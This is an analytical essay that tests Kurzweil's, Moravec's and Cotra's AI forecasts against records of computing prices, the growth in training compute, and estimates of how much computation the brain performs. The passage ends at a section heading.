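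In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), Kurzweil had also described the Singularity as a future period of technological change so fast that it would alter human life irreversibly. *The Prophet*, The New Republic's review of the 2024 book, called the idea "somewhat hard to pin down by design" and found Kurzweil more confident than ever. The vagueness makes him hard to judge, because an observer in 2045 could reach opposite verdicts depending on which definition they chose.

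In the book, Kurzweil also had to account for large language models, which did not exist in 2005. He called GPT-4 and Gemini "encouraging steps on the road to general intelligence" and presented them as a result of the fall in computing prices that he had charted. He wrote that researchers had known since the 1960s that neural networks might work better with more layers, but that until the 2010s no one could practically supply enough computing power and data to train such networks. By his figures, a dollar bought 2.8 billion times as much computing in 2016 as in 1969.

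Kurzweil answered his doubters with a story about Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT. In October 2014, Poggio thought machines were at least twenty years from being able to describe the contents of a picture. The following month, Google unveiled a system that could do it, and Poggio then questioned whether the ability amounted to real intelligence. Kurzweil argued that people underestimate how far AI has come because they call a task uniquely human until a machine does it, and then think less of the task. The story is a fair warning against trusting expert pessimism, but it gives less support to the 2029 date, because an expert can be far too pessimistic about one task without Kurzweil being right about all of them.

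Reviewers noticed that the forecast had changed little. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* described his tone and expectations as barely changed in twenty years, though it dated the Singularity to "some time in the 2040s", which is looser than the book's "by 2045". Quiggin reprinted his review of the earlier book in 2026 and remarked that it had previewed nearly all the claims he had been reading lately.

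Kurzweil has not revised either date since. In September 2026, the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported that he stood by his forecast for around 2029 and still expected a millionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045 (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, 2026).

### Why repeating a date adds no evidence

A forecast gains support when something happens that would have been unlikely if the forecast were wrong, not when its author repeats it. Kurzweil deserves credit for 2029 because he chose it in 1999, when, by his account, the experts at a Stanford conference on his prediction expected human-level AI to take a hundred years on average. Restating the date in 2024 was much less bold. Forecasters on the platform Metaculus had already moved to it by May 2022, and Kurzweil himself told Science Friday that the milestone would probably come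 early.

Kurzweil's consistency about 2029 even counts slightly against his method. Between 1999 and 2024, he moved the hardware year from 2020 to 2023 in some of his calculations and lengthened the doubling time from twelve months to sixteen. If the trillion in his interview was a considered figure, he also cut his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain to a ten-thousandth of what it had been in 2005. At sixteen months per doubling, that cut alone should have brought the hardware date forward by almost eighteen years. He may have been speaking loosely, or have meant a trillion for each dollar, which comes to 10^15 for $1,000 and is much closer to his old figure. Either way, he kept the 2029 date when the numbers behind it changed, which suggests that he was not recalculating it from them.

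The updated price chart is new evidence about the cost of computing, because prices could have stopped falling but did not. It has no bearing on the decade Kurzweil allowed for software.

Progress towards 2029 is also weak evidence for 2045. If a machine passed a strict Turing test in 2029, Kurzweil would have been right about AI, but his second forecast would still require surgeons or engineers to link millions of healthy brains to the cloud, and people to want it. Success in 2029 would make 2045 somewhat more likely, because he expects superhuman AI to help design those links, but human-level AI could exist for decades without anyone merging with it. The 2005 version of the forecast depends even less on AI, because it only counts hardware. The computer industry could meet Kurzweil's threshold by adding 10^35 calculations per second in a year, without anyone having written a program as intelligent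 as a person.

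## Whether computing became as cheap as forecast, and who paid for the rest

Published speeds and prices support Moravec's supercomputer forecast. In *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to perform 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. A university built a machine that fast in 2003 for about half that price.

### Ten trillion operations a second

TOP500 (2001), a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, put IBM's ASCI White first in June 2001. ASCI White's processors had a combined theoretical peak of 12.3 trillion FLOP/s, but the machine reached 7.2 trillion on Linpack, the ranking's test, which involves solving a large set of equations. A year later, TOP500 (2002) listed Japan's Earth Simulator at 35.9 trillion on the same test. So a machine as fast as Moravec specified existed by 2001 if judged by theoretical peak, and by 2002 if judged by measured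 speed.

The Earth Simulator was far too expensive to count as a success for his forecast. It cost an estimated $250 million to $350 million, according to Nystrom's article *Great X-pectations*. The following year, Virginia Tech built System X, a cluster of 1,100 Apple desktop computers, for $5.2 million. TOP500 ranked it third in the world in November 2003, with a measured speed of 10.3 trillion FLOP/s.

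System X's price understated its full cost, because student volunteers unpacked the computers in return for pizza and T-shirts. But Virginia Tech could have spent nearly twice as much and still met Moravec's condition six years early. If his curve doubled every eighteen months, System X provided roughly thirty times as much computing per dollar as the curve implied for 2003.

In a footnote to his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that Moravec "just about nailed" this forecast and that the actual year was 2008. He named no machine, and the rankings show that his date is six years too late for the speed and five for the price. He may have been thinking of the first computer to reach a quadrillion operations a second, which appeared in 2008 but was a hundred times faster than Moravec's forecast required. The mistake makes Moravec's date look more accurate than it was. It also weakens Yudkowsky's own objection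 that AI lacked more than computing power, because by 2010 computers capable of 10 trillion operations a second had already existed for eight years.

### What $1,000 of 1998 money buys

US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 is equivalent to about $2,000 today. The fastest hardware at that price is a graphics card. Its chip, a GPU, draws the images in video games by doing thousands of small calculations at once. Neural networks use the same kind of calculation, so AI developers adopted these chips.

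Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999 and the RTX 5080 at $999 in January 2025, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. By August 2026, their median prices at the US retailer Newegg had risen to about $4,700 and $1,500, according to Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026). At those prices, $2,000 buys an RTX 5080 and leaves about $500 for the rest of the computer, whereas at launch prices it would have bought an RTX 5090 alone.

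A card's speed depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Shorter numbers take less circuitry and memory, so the card can process more of them each second. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* gives the RTX 5090's speed at each precision. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080* lists 10,752 cores running at up to 2.62 billion cycles a second. Each core can do two 32-bit operations per cycle, so the RTX 5080 can do up to 5.6 × 10^13 of them a second. The table's other RTX 5080 figures assume that its speed changes with precision in the same proportions as the RTX 5090's, since the two cards share a design.

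| Precision | RTX 5090, operations per second | RTX 5080, operations per second | RTX 5080 compared with Moravec's 10^14 | RTX 5080 compared with Kurzweil's 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 8.8 × 10^11 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 32-bit | 1.0 × 10^14 | 5.6 × 10^13 | 56% | 0.6% |
| 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 110% | 1.1% |
| 8-bit | 4.2 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^14 | 230% | 2.3% |
| 4-bit | 1.7 × 10^15 | 9.0 × 10^14 | 900% | 9% |
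| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 3.4 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^15 | 1,800% | 18% |

A $2,000 computer in 2026 meets Moravec's target at 16 bits and reaches a little over half of it at 32 bits, more than three years before his 2030 deadline. The RTX 5090 alone, at its launch price, reached the target at 32 bits in January 2025, the year he had given in *Robot*.

Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020, or by 2023 on his fitted curve, failed. No row of the table reaches that figure, even for the faster card at its launch price. At 32-bit precision, the RTX 5080 falls short by a factor of nearly 180. Which of the two men chose the better target is a separate question about the brain.

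### Which precision, and what counts as an operation

The choice of precision changes the result by a factor of 2,000, so it needs a justification. Scientists use 64-bit numbers for simulations in which small errors build up. At that precision, the measured speed of System X in 2003 was six times the theoretical peak of the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32 bits for its chart but notes that AI training usually runs at lower precision, which is faster.

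For a comparison with the brain, 8-bit or 16-bit precision seems fairest. Moravec based his estimate on programs that process camera images, which typically store each pixel's brightness in eight bits. Synapses are also noisy, as Yudkowsky points out, so nothing suggests that the brain calculates to many decimal places.

The 4-bit figures are harder to defend. The largest number in the table can also be reached only when the chip can skip zeros arranged in a particular pattern. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*, much of the RTX 5090's advertised gain over the previous flagship, the RTX 4090, came from its new support for 4-bit numbers. At the same precision, the RTX 5090 was only 27% faster.

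Converting instructions to FLOP adds another uncertainty. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 21,760 cores and a top speed of 2.41 billion cycles a second, which multiply to 52 trillion instructions a second. This is half the card's 32-bit speed in FLOP/s, because one instruction can multiply two numbers and add a third, which the industry counts as two operations. Counting instructions would therefore halve the 32-bit figures. But some of the 100 instructions that Moravec allowed for detecting an edge only moved data, so the job needs fewer than 100 arithmetic operations.

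A more serious difficulty is that Moravec stated his requirement for a universal computer, one that can run any program at full speed, and warned that such a machine may need ten or more times the resources of a specialised one. His example was Deep Blue, which was worth 3 million MIPS at chess but only 1,000 MIPS at anything else. A graphics card falls between the two, because it reaches its peak speed only when its cores can do the same operation on many numbers at once. Dividing the 2026 computer's 16-bit speed by ten to account for this would leave it well short of Moravec's target. But modern AI relies on the very calculations that these chips do well, so a tenfold discount seems too harsh.

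Moravec's forecast that the required hardware would be cheap in the 2020s is close for speed but badly wrong for memory. In 2026, the RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes of memory, about one three-thousandth of the 100 million he estimated for the brain. He described machines with too little memory for their speed as fast but limited to small programs.

### Why prices stopped halving every year

Since 1999, computing per dollar has grown more slowly than the yearly doubling that Moravec and Kurzweil saw in the late 1990s. Apple's iBook gave a little over 300 MIPS per $1,000 in 1999. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the same amount, adjusted for inflation, bought about 180,000 times as much 32-bit computing in 2026. That is 17.5 doublings in 27 years, or one every 19 months. The doubling time is 28 months at 64 bits and more than 14 months even on the most favorable 4-bit figure. If computing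 per dollar had doubled every year, $1,000 in 1999 money would now buy about 4.2 × 10^16 operations per second, which is more than Kurzweil's requirement and roughly 750 times what the RTX 5080 does at 32 bits.

A large part of the slowdown has a physical cause. For decades, making transistors smaller also let them run faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly:

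power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and reduce its voltage by the same factor. Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, also falls by k, and it can switch k times as fast. Its power use becomes:

(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

Under Dennard scaling, when the length and width of transistors shrink by a factor of k, each takes up 1/k² of the area, so k² times as many fit on the chip. They also run faster, and the chip uses the same power as before.

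It broke down in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Transistors designed for very low voltages do not switch off completely, so they leak current, which produces heat. With the voltage fixed, the formula gives (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, so each smaller transistor uses as much power as the larger one did. Fitting k² times as many into the same space and running them at the higher speed would then produce k² times as much heat.

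Chip designers responded by holding clock speeds down. ASCI White's processors ran at 375 million cycles a second in 2001, and System X's at 2 billion in 2003. More than twenty years later, the RTX 5090 reaches 2.41 billion. Desktop processors run faster than graphics chips, but their top speeds have also less than doubled since the mid-2000s. Designers used the extra transistors to build more cores and special circuits for low-precision arithmetic, which help only programs that can split their work into many parallel pieces.

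Moravec knew about the warnings over heat but took them too lightly. He recalled that engineers in the 1970s had predicted that chips would soon overheat, and that the industry had solved the problem, partly by reducing voltages. When similar articles appeared in 1996, he took them as another false alarm. But voltages could not keep falling. He also expected components based on quantum interference to begin taking over within about a decade and perhaps speed up progress further. Instead, ordinary transistors remained in use and progress slowed.

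The slowdown is clear in the chips that train AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that their price-performance has improved by about 35% a year, doubling every 28 months. That amounts to a twentyfold improvement per decade, compared with the thousandfold pace that Moravec's summary of his book gave for the late 1990s. The nineteen-month average for consumer machines is shorter because it starts in the boom years before Dennard scaling ended and includes a one-off gain from switching to graphics chips.

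Progress has recently sped up. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. This measure multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's score. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 for 5.5 times the price.

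These prices reflect profit margins as well as engineering. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip delivered two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Google paid little more than its manufacturing partners charged, whereas Nvidia's customers also paid Nvidia's large profit margin.

For consumers, computing stopped getting cheaper in 2026 and became more expensive. The Next Web reported that Asus and Gigabyte had raised graphics-card prices twice that year, blaming the first increase on a shortage of memory chips. At the August price, a dollar spent on an RTX 5090 bought less than half as much computing as at launch. A hardware forecast that was correct one year can therefore be wrong the next, even if the technology hasn't changed.

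### The budget Moravec ruled out

Moravec expected human-level AI to arrive only once computers were cheap, because he had seen research budgets shrink. AI laboratories had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Budgets fell as fast as prices, so the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. He thought laboratories would stay poor, and that a $20 million supercomputer was too valuable to use for imitating one person.

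This argument is flawed because a trained program can be copied. If a $20 million machine produces a program that does the work of a thousand people, the cost is $20,000 per person, and it falls further as the developer makes more copies. Moravec had expected factories to copy trained programs into robots, but he did not work out how copying would change what a developer was willing to pay.

The factory computers he expected fell far short of what AI training came to require. A factory computer with a thousand times the power of a robot's $1,000 brain would perform 10^17 operations per second and, at the same price per unit of computing power, cost about $1 million. It could have trained GPT-3 in 36 days. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The factory computer would have needed about 160 years for that.

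Moravec had noticed that computer chess was an exception to the shortage of money, because its prestige had attracted large companies, which gave chess programmers far better machines than other AI researchers had. Something similar happened with the board game Go. In January 2016 DeepMind, a company owned by Google, used 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for its program AlphaGo Lee, according to Epoch AI. That was 4,000 times as much as the University of Toronto had used in 2012 for AlexNet, a program for recognising images. At 35% a year, chips would have become less than three times as cost-effective over that period.

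Moravec's expectation fits the early years of deep learning better. Universities and research institutes built every 2010 and 2011 model in Epoch AI's list, when the field had little money. Companies began to spend heavily only after these cheap experiments produced results. He was partly right that affordable hardware had to come first, but he didn't foresee how much companies would then spend to get more computing than it provided.

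### How much came from cheaper chips

Training compute has grown far faster than chips have become cheaper. It is the product of three things:

training compute = computing speed per dollar × money spent on hardware × length of the training run

When factors multiply, logarithms give a fair way to divide the total's growth among them. If one factor grows tenfold and another a hundredfold, the total grows a thousandfold, or by three powers of ten. The first factor contributed one of those three, or a third of the growth.

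Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Each dollar therefore bought about 1.43 times as much computing as the year before. Epoch AI also estimates that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 each year, which implies that the money invested in the hardware itself grew 2.5-fold a year (3.5 ÷ 1.4).

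Epoch AI reports that since 2018, the chips used in leading models have become 1.41 times faster each year, while their number has grown 1.69-fold and training runs have become 1.53 times longer. Newer chips also cost more, so computing has not become cheaper as quickly as chips have become faster. If we use the 35% annual gain in price-performance and attribute the rest of the growth in chip speed to higher spending, hardware spending grew about 1.77-fold a year.

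A rougher calculation goes back to 2010. The largest model Epoch AI lists for that year is a language model from Johns Hopkins University, which used 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP. Grok 4 used about nine billion times as much, a 4.7-fold increase each year. This matches the figure in Epoch AI's detailed results, although its summary gives 4.4. Chips that improved by 35% a year would account for only an 84-fold increase over the whole period.

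| Period | Yearly growth in training compute | Cheaper computing | Larger hardware budgets | Longer training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2025 | 4.7-fold | 19% | 81%, including longer runs | |
| Since 2018 | 3.6-fold | 23% | 44% | 33% |
| Since 2020 | 5-fold | 22% | 57% | 21% |

The total for 2018 is the product of the three factors. Epoch AI's direct estimate for that period is higher, at 4.2, because Epoch does not have all three figures for every model. The figure for 2010 assumes that chips improved at the same rate throughout.

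Longer runs also cost more, because they occupy the hardware for longer. Cheaper computing therefore accounts for about a fifth of the growth in each period, and greater spending for the rest. If developers had kept to the budget and training time of 2010, the largest model in 2025 would have used about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, a quarter of what OpenAI used for its first GPT model in 2018. With computing per dollar growing 35% a year, they could not have trained a model on the scale of Grok 4 until about 2087. Even with the yearly doubling that Moravec observed, they would have had to wait until about 2043.

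This division understates the importance of falling prices if they encouraged the spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as a Jevons paradox, in which people spend more in total on a resource as it becomes cheaper to use. At 2010 prices, the computing for Grok 4 would have cost about 84 times as much, and nobody would have paid for it. But falling prices don't always lead to more spending. By Moravec's account, computing became far cheaper between 1960 and 1990, while AI researchers' budgets shrank.

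### The spending of 2026

The sums involved are now far larger than Moravec's $20 million. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI (2026) reported that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, so the site has about 15 million times the computing speed that Moravec thought was needed to match a human brain.

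Chip buyers also spent more rather than waiting for prices to fall. Epoch AI's quarterly figures put AI chip sales at about $3.8 billion in early 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Over the same period, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. On the logarithmic measure, higher spending accounted for three-quarters of the growth in computing sold.

In April 2026, Axios reported that the biggest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year, some of it in leases, power contracts and upkeep. By May, Epoch AI put AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Only part of this goes towards building the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025.

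Kurzweil was closer on total spending than on price. In 2005 he assumed that the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, and investment in AI alone has almost reached that level. But at the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.75 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, less than a fiftieth of what he had expected by 2020. He also forecast that in the early 2030s a year's new computers would add 10^26 calculations per second. A year of AI chip sales at the late-2025 rate would add about 4 × 10^22. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and if that continued, sales would reach his figure in about 2034. His forecast of total computing power could turn out nearly right because buyers' spending made up for much of his error on price.

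That growth will be hard to sustain. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The leading laboratories are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their profits and may cost more than they can raise on their own, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

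Training runs cannot keep getting longer either. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit in about 2027. If budgets also stopped growing, training compute would increase only as fast as chips became cheaper, which at recent rates would mean 35% to 49% a year instead of fivefold.

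## How much computing human-level AI was thought to need

Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. A computer that fast became affordable in the mid-2020s, close to his schedule. That counts in his favour only if his estimate was a good guide to what AI needs, and other estimates range from a tenth of his to ten million times as much. The early forecasters also estimated the computing needed to run a mind, and training one has turned out to take vastly more.

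### Estimates of the brain's speed

Moravec scaled up from the retina, and Kurzweil in 1999 counted the connections between neurons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used both approaches in 1997. He took his low figure of 10^14 from Moravec. For his high figure he assumed 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at every synapse, and 5 bits of information in each signal:

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second

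He rounded this to 10^17. In 2005 Kurzweil also drew on Moravec's retina estimate, along with simulations of the hearing system and the cerebellum. These pointed to between 10^14 and 10^15, and he raised the number to 10^16 to be cautious. So the early estimates agree partly because they share a calculation.

The most careful estimate came much later, in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than thirty experts. His preferred method estimates the computing needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what they do together. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and he allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's 1999 figure falls inside that range, but he assumed 200 calculations a second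 at every connection, whereas Carlsmith estimated that the average synapse receives a signal about once a second or less.

Carlsmith gave less weight to Moravec's method because it isn't clear how many operations a program needs to do everything the retina does, and the rest of the brain may work differently. Estimates based on newer neural-network models of retinal cells are higher than Moravec's, though Carlsmith thought them even weaker evidence. He also calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, the physical law that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

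He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The minimum might be far lower, because a clever program need not work the way a brain does to match human abilities.

Some estimates are much higher. Dettmers counted computation inside each neuron as well as between neurons, and estimated at least about 10^21. The table shows how far each figure would shift Moravec's date for cheap brain-equivalent hardware. The last column uses Epoch AI's doubling time for the price-performance of chips that train AI.

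| Estimate | Operations per second | Change in date, doubling every 18 months | Change in date, doubling every 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | none | none |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10^14 to 10^17 | up to 15 years later | up to 23 years later |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 11 years later | 18 years later |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 10 years later | 16 years later |
| Dettmers, 2015 | at least 10^21 | 35 years later | 54 years later |
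| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^13 to 10^17 | 5 years earlier to 15 later | 8 years earlier to 23 later |

Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000. Hardware progress would take 20 years to cover that range at the faster pace and 31 years at the slower one. As progress slowed, the same error in estimating the computing needed shifted the forecast date by more years.

A brain-like machine needs memory as well as speed. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation whose connection strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes of memory. Izhikevich didn't have that much, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. The 10,000 terabytes is a hundred times the memory Moravec allowed for a whole brain, and it would fill about 300,000 RTX 5090 graphics cards.

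### Running a mind and training one

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. To produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, it performs about two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10^11 in total. A machine running at Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second could therefore produce nearly 300 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can read.

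During training, the model worked through 300 billion tokens. Each one took about six operations per parameter, because the computer had to make a prediction, work out how every parameter had contributed to the error, and then correct it:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The gap between running and training also appears outside language models. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

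Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-3. Consider a training run of 10^26 FLOP on a machine that performs 10^14 FLOP/s:

10^26 ÷ 10^14 = 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years

That is roughly a thousand human lifetimes of thirty years each. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, trained in 2025, is five times larger, or about five thousand lifetimes. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. The Colossus 2 data centre could do that much computing in a hundred days at 40% of its peak speed.

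A developer can shorten training by using many machines at once. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year takes about 32,000 of Moravec's computers, which would cost $32 million at $1,000 each. Companies now spend far more than that, so the omission affected his dates less than its size suggests. But a forecaster who assumed that a single $1,000 machine had to finish the training in a year would have needed to add another fifteen doublings, or about 22 years at eighteen months each.

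The comparison also raises a problem for Moravec's estimate of the brain. By his figure, a person's brain performs about 10^23 operations in its first thirty years. That is a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which was nowhere near as capable as a thirty-year-old. His figure may be too low, the brain may learn far more from each operation than the methods of 2020 did, or a newborn's brain may start with a great deal already built in by evolution. A forecast based only on the speed of an adult brain leaves out all three possibilities.

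Later forecasters changed the method to deal with this. Ajeya Cotra started from the computing it would take to train something like a brain, rather than from the number of operations a brain performs each second. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the older method to Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In about 2000, Legg also predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s.

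By including the computing needed for training, her change corrects an underestimate and also quantifies part of the software problem, which the original formula left out altogether. As Carlsmith pointed out, training turns computing and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra worked with Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy and built on his estimates. In her 2020 report, she asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander, reviewing the report for Astral Codex Ten in 2022, thought such a model would probably need to be about as smart as a human.

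She didn't know how much training such a model would need, so she made six guesses and gave each a weight. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI's guide to the report, and all of them assume the training methods of 2020.

| Anchor | What the model's training is assumed to match | Median requirement, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
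| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, on tasks lasting from minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, on tasks lasting from days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
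| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the one most like Moravec's method. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years, which is about 10^9 seconds. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher, because she expected machine learning to be less efficient than a brain and because the raw calculation implied that models no larger than some that already existed had a good chance of being transformative. Those existing models plainly weren't.

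To estimate the computing done over the course of evolution, she assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems were alive at any one time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm. The estimate treats natural selection as a very wasteful search that eventually found the human brain.

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight between them. Each multiplies three quantities:

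training compute = computing per second of experience × number of examples × length of each example

Cotra based the computing per second of experience on the brain, and the number of examples on measured links between the size of a network and the data it needs. A second of experience is the time a model takes to process what a person would take in during one second, which for text is three or four words. She had no good way to estimate the length of each example, which she called the effective horizon and defined as the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model improved it or made it worse. Someone can check a guess at the next word immediately, but may need months to find out whether a business plan was any good. Her horizons ran from one second to a billion seconds, and she considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the report.

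She then estimated when someone could afford the training. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, that better methods would halve the computing needed for training every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP.

Together, these gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra wrote that her numbers were "very much in flux" and that she had concentrated on the model's structure. She also thought the model overestimated the probability for the near future, because it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated it for the distant future, when researchers might have found other routes to AI.

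Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the report on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that some of its conclusions hold without most of the detailed estimates, including that AI models would probably become comparable in size to the human brain within a decade or so, and that even some of the most extreme computing requirements would probably become affordable this century. This reasonably supports using the anchors to rule out very late dates, but it gives little reason to trust a median of 2052.

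### What happened between 2020 and 2025

Alexander returned to the report in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought it had been right about nearly everything except the date. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox that compared recent data with the assumptions made by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher.

Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023. His version, published by Open Philanthropy, measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computing used multiplied by the gain from better methods. For example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. The model also assumes that AI speeds up the research that improves AI. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

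Alexander reports that both forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. They came close on spending and on the price of computing. They did not account for longer training runs, and they badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was nearer 200%. On a logarithmic scale, the underestimate of algorithmic progress explains about three-quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth.

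Other evidence supports the higher rate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also puts the gain from better training techniques and data at threefold a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) checks a 2024 essay that predicted roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. It cites an audit that found this pace "roughly supported".

The figure of 3.6 for Cotra is less certain. Crox compared growth of about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model with about twelvefold in the data. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, as Epoch AI lists them, also multiply to about 2.5. The 3.6 may reflect the faster growth she expected before then, but both figures are far too low.

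The next table shows how this changes her dates. It starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and gives the year effective compute would reach each requirement if growth never slowed.

| Anchor | Growing 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2031 | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2041 | 2035 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 2048 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2054 | 2044 | 2033 |
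| Evolution | 2064 | 2052 | 2037 |

The anchor that Cotra weighted most heavily gives a date close to her median if growth is slow, and 2031 if growth matches the measured rate.

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, then assumed slower progress than it had found, because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Alexander thinks her estimate was wrong because image recognition was by then an easy task with few large gains left, while the hardest problems in AI still had room for many.

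Two critics had noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist mainly argued that Cotra's model amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue, but also noted that her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected faster algorithmic progress and thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for growth rates that might vary. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he wrote that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040.

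A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have favoured a respectable date in the 2050s, in which case Cotra would have adjusted some other input if she had got algorithmic progress right. Alexander replied that she had little choice of figure because only one usable study existed, and that the forecast would have been far too late even without her downward adjustment. The reader pointed out that when Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, she made about five changes to the model, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress. This shows that a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in 2020, but not that pressure influenced her. She also revised the forecast before ChatGPT made early dates fashionable.

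### How much the requirement matters

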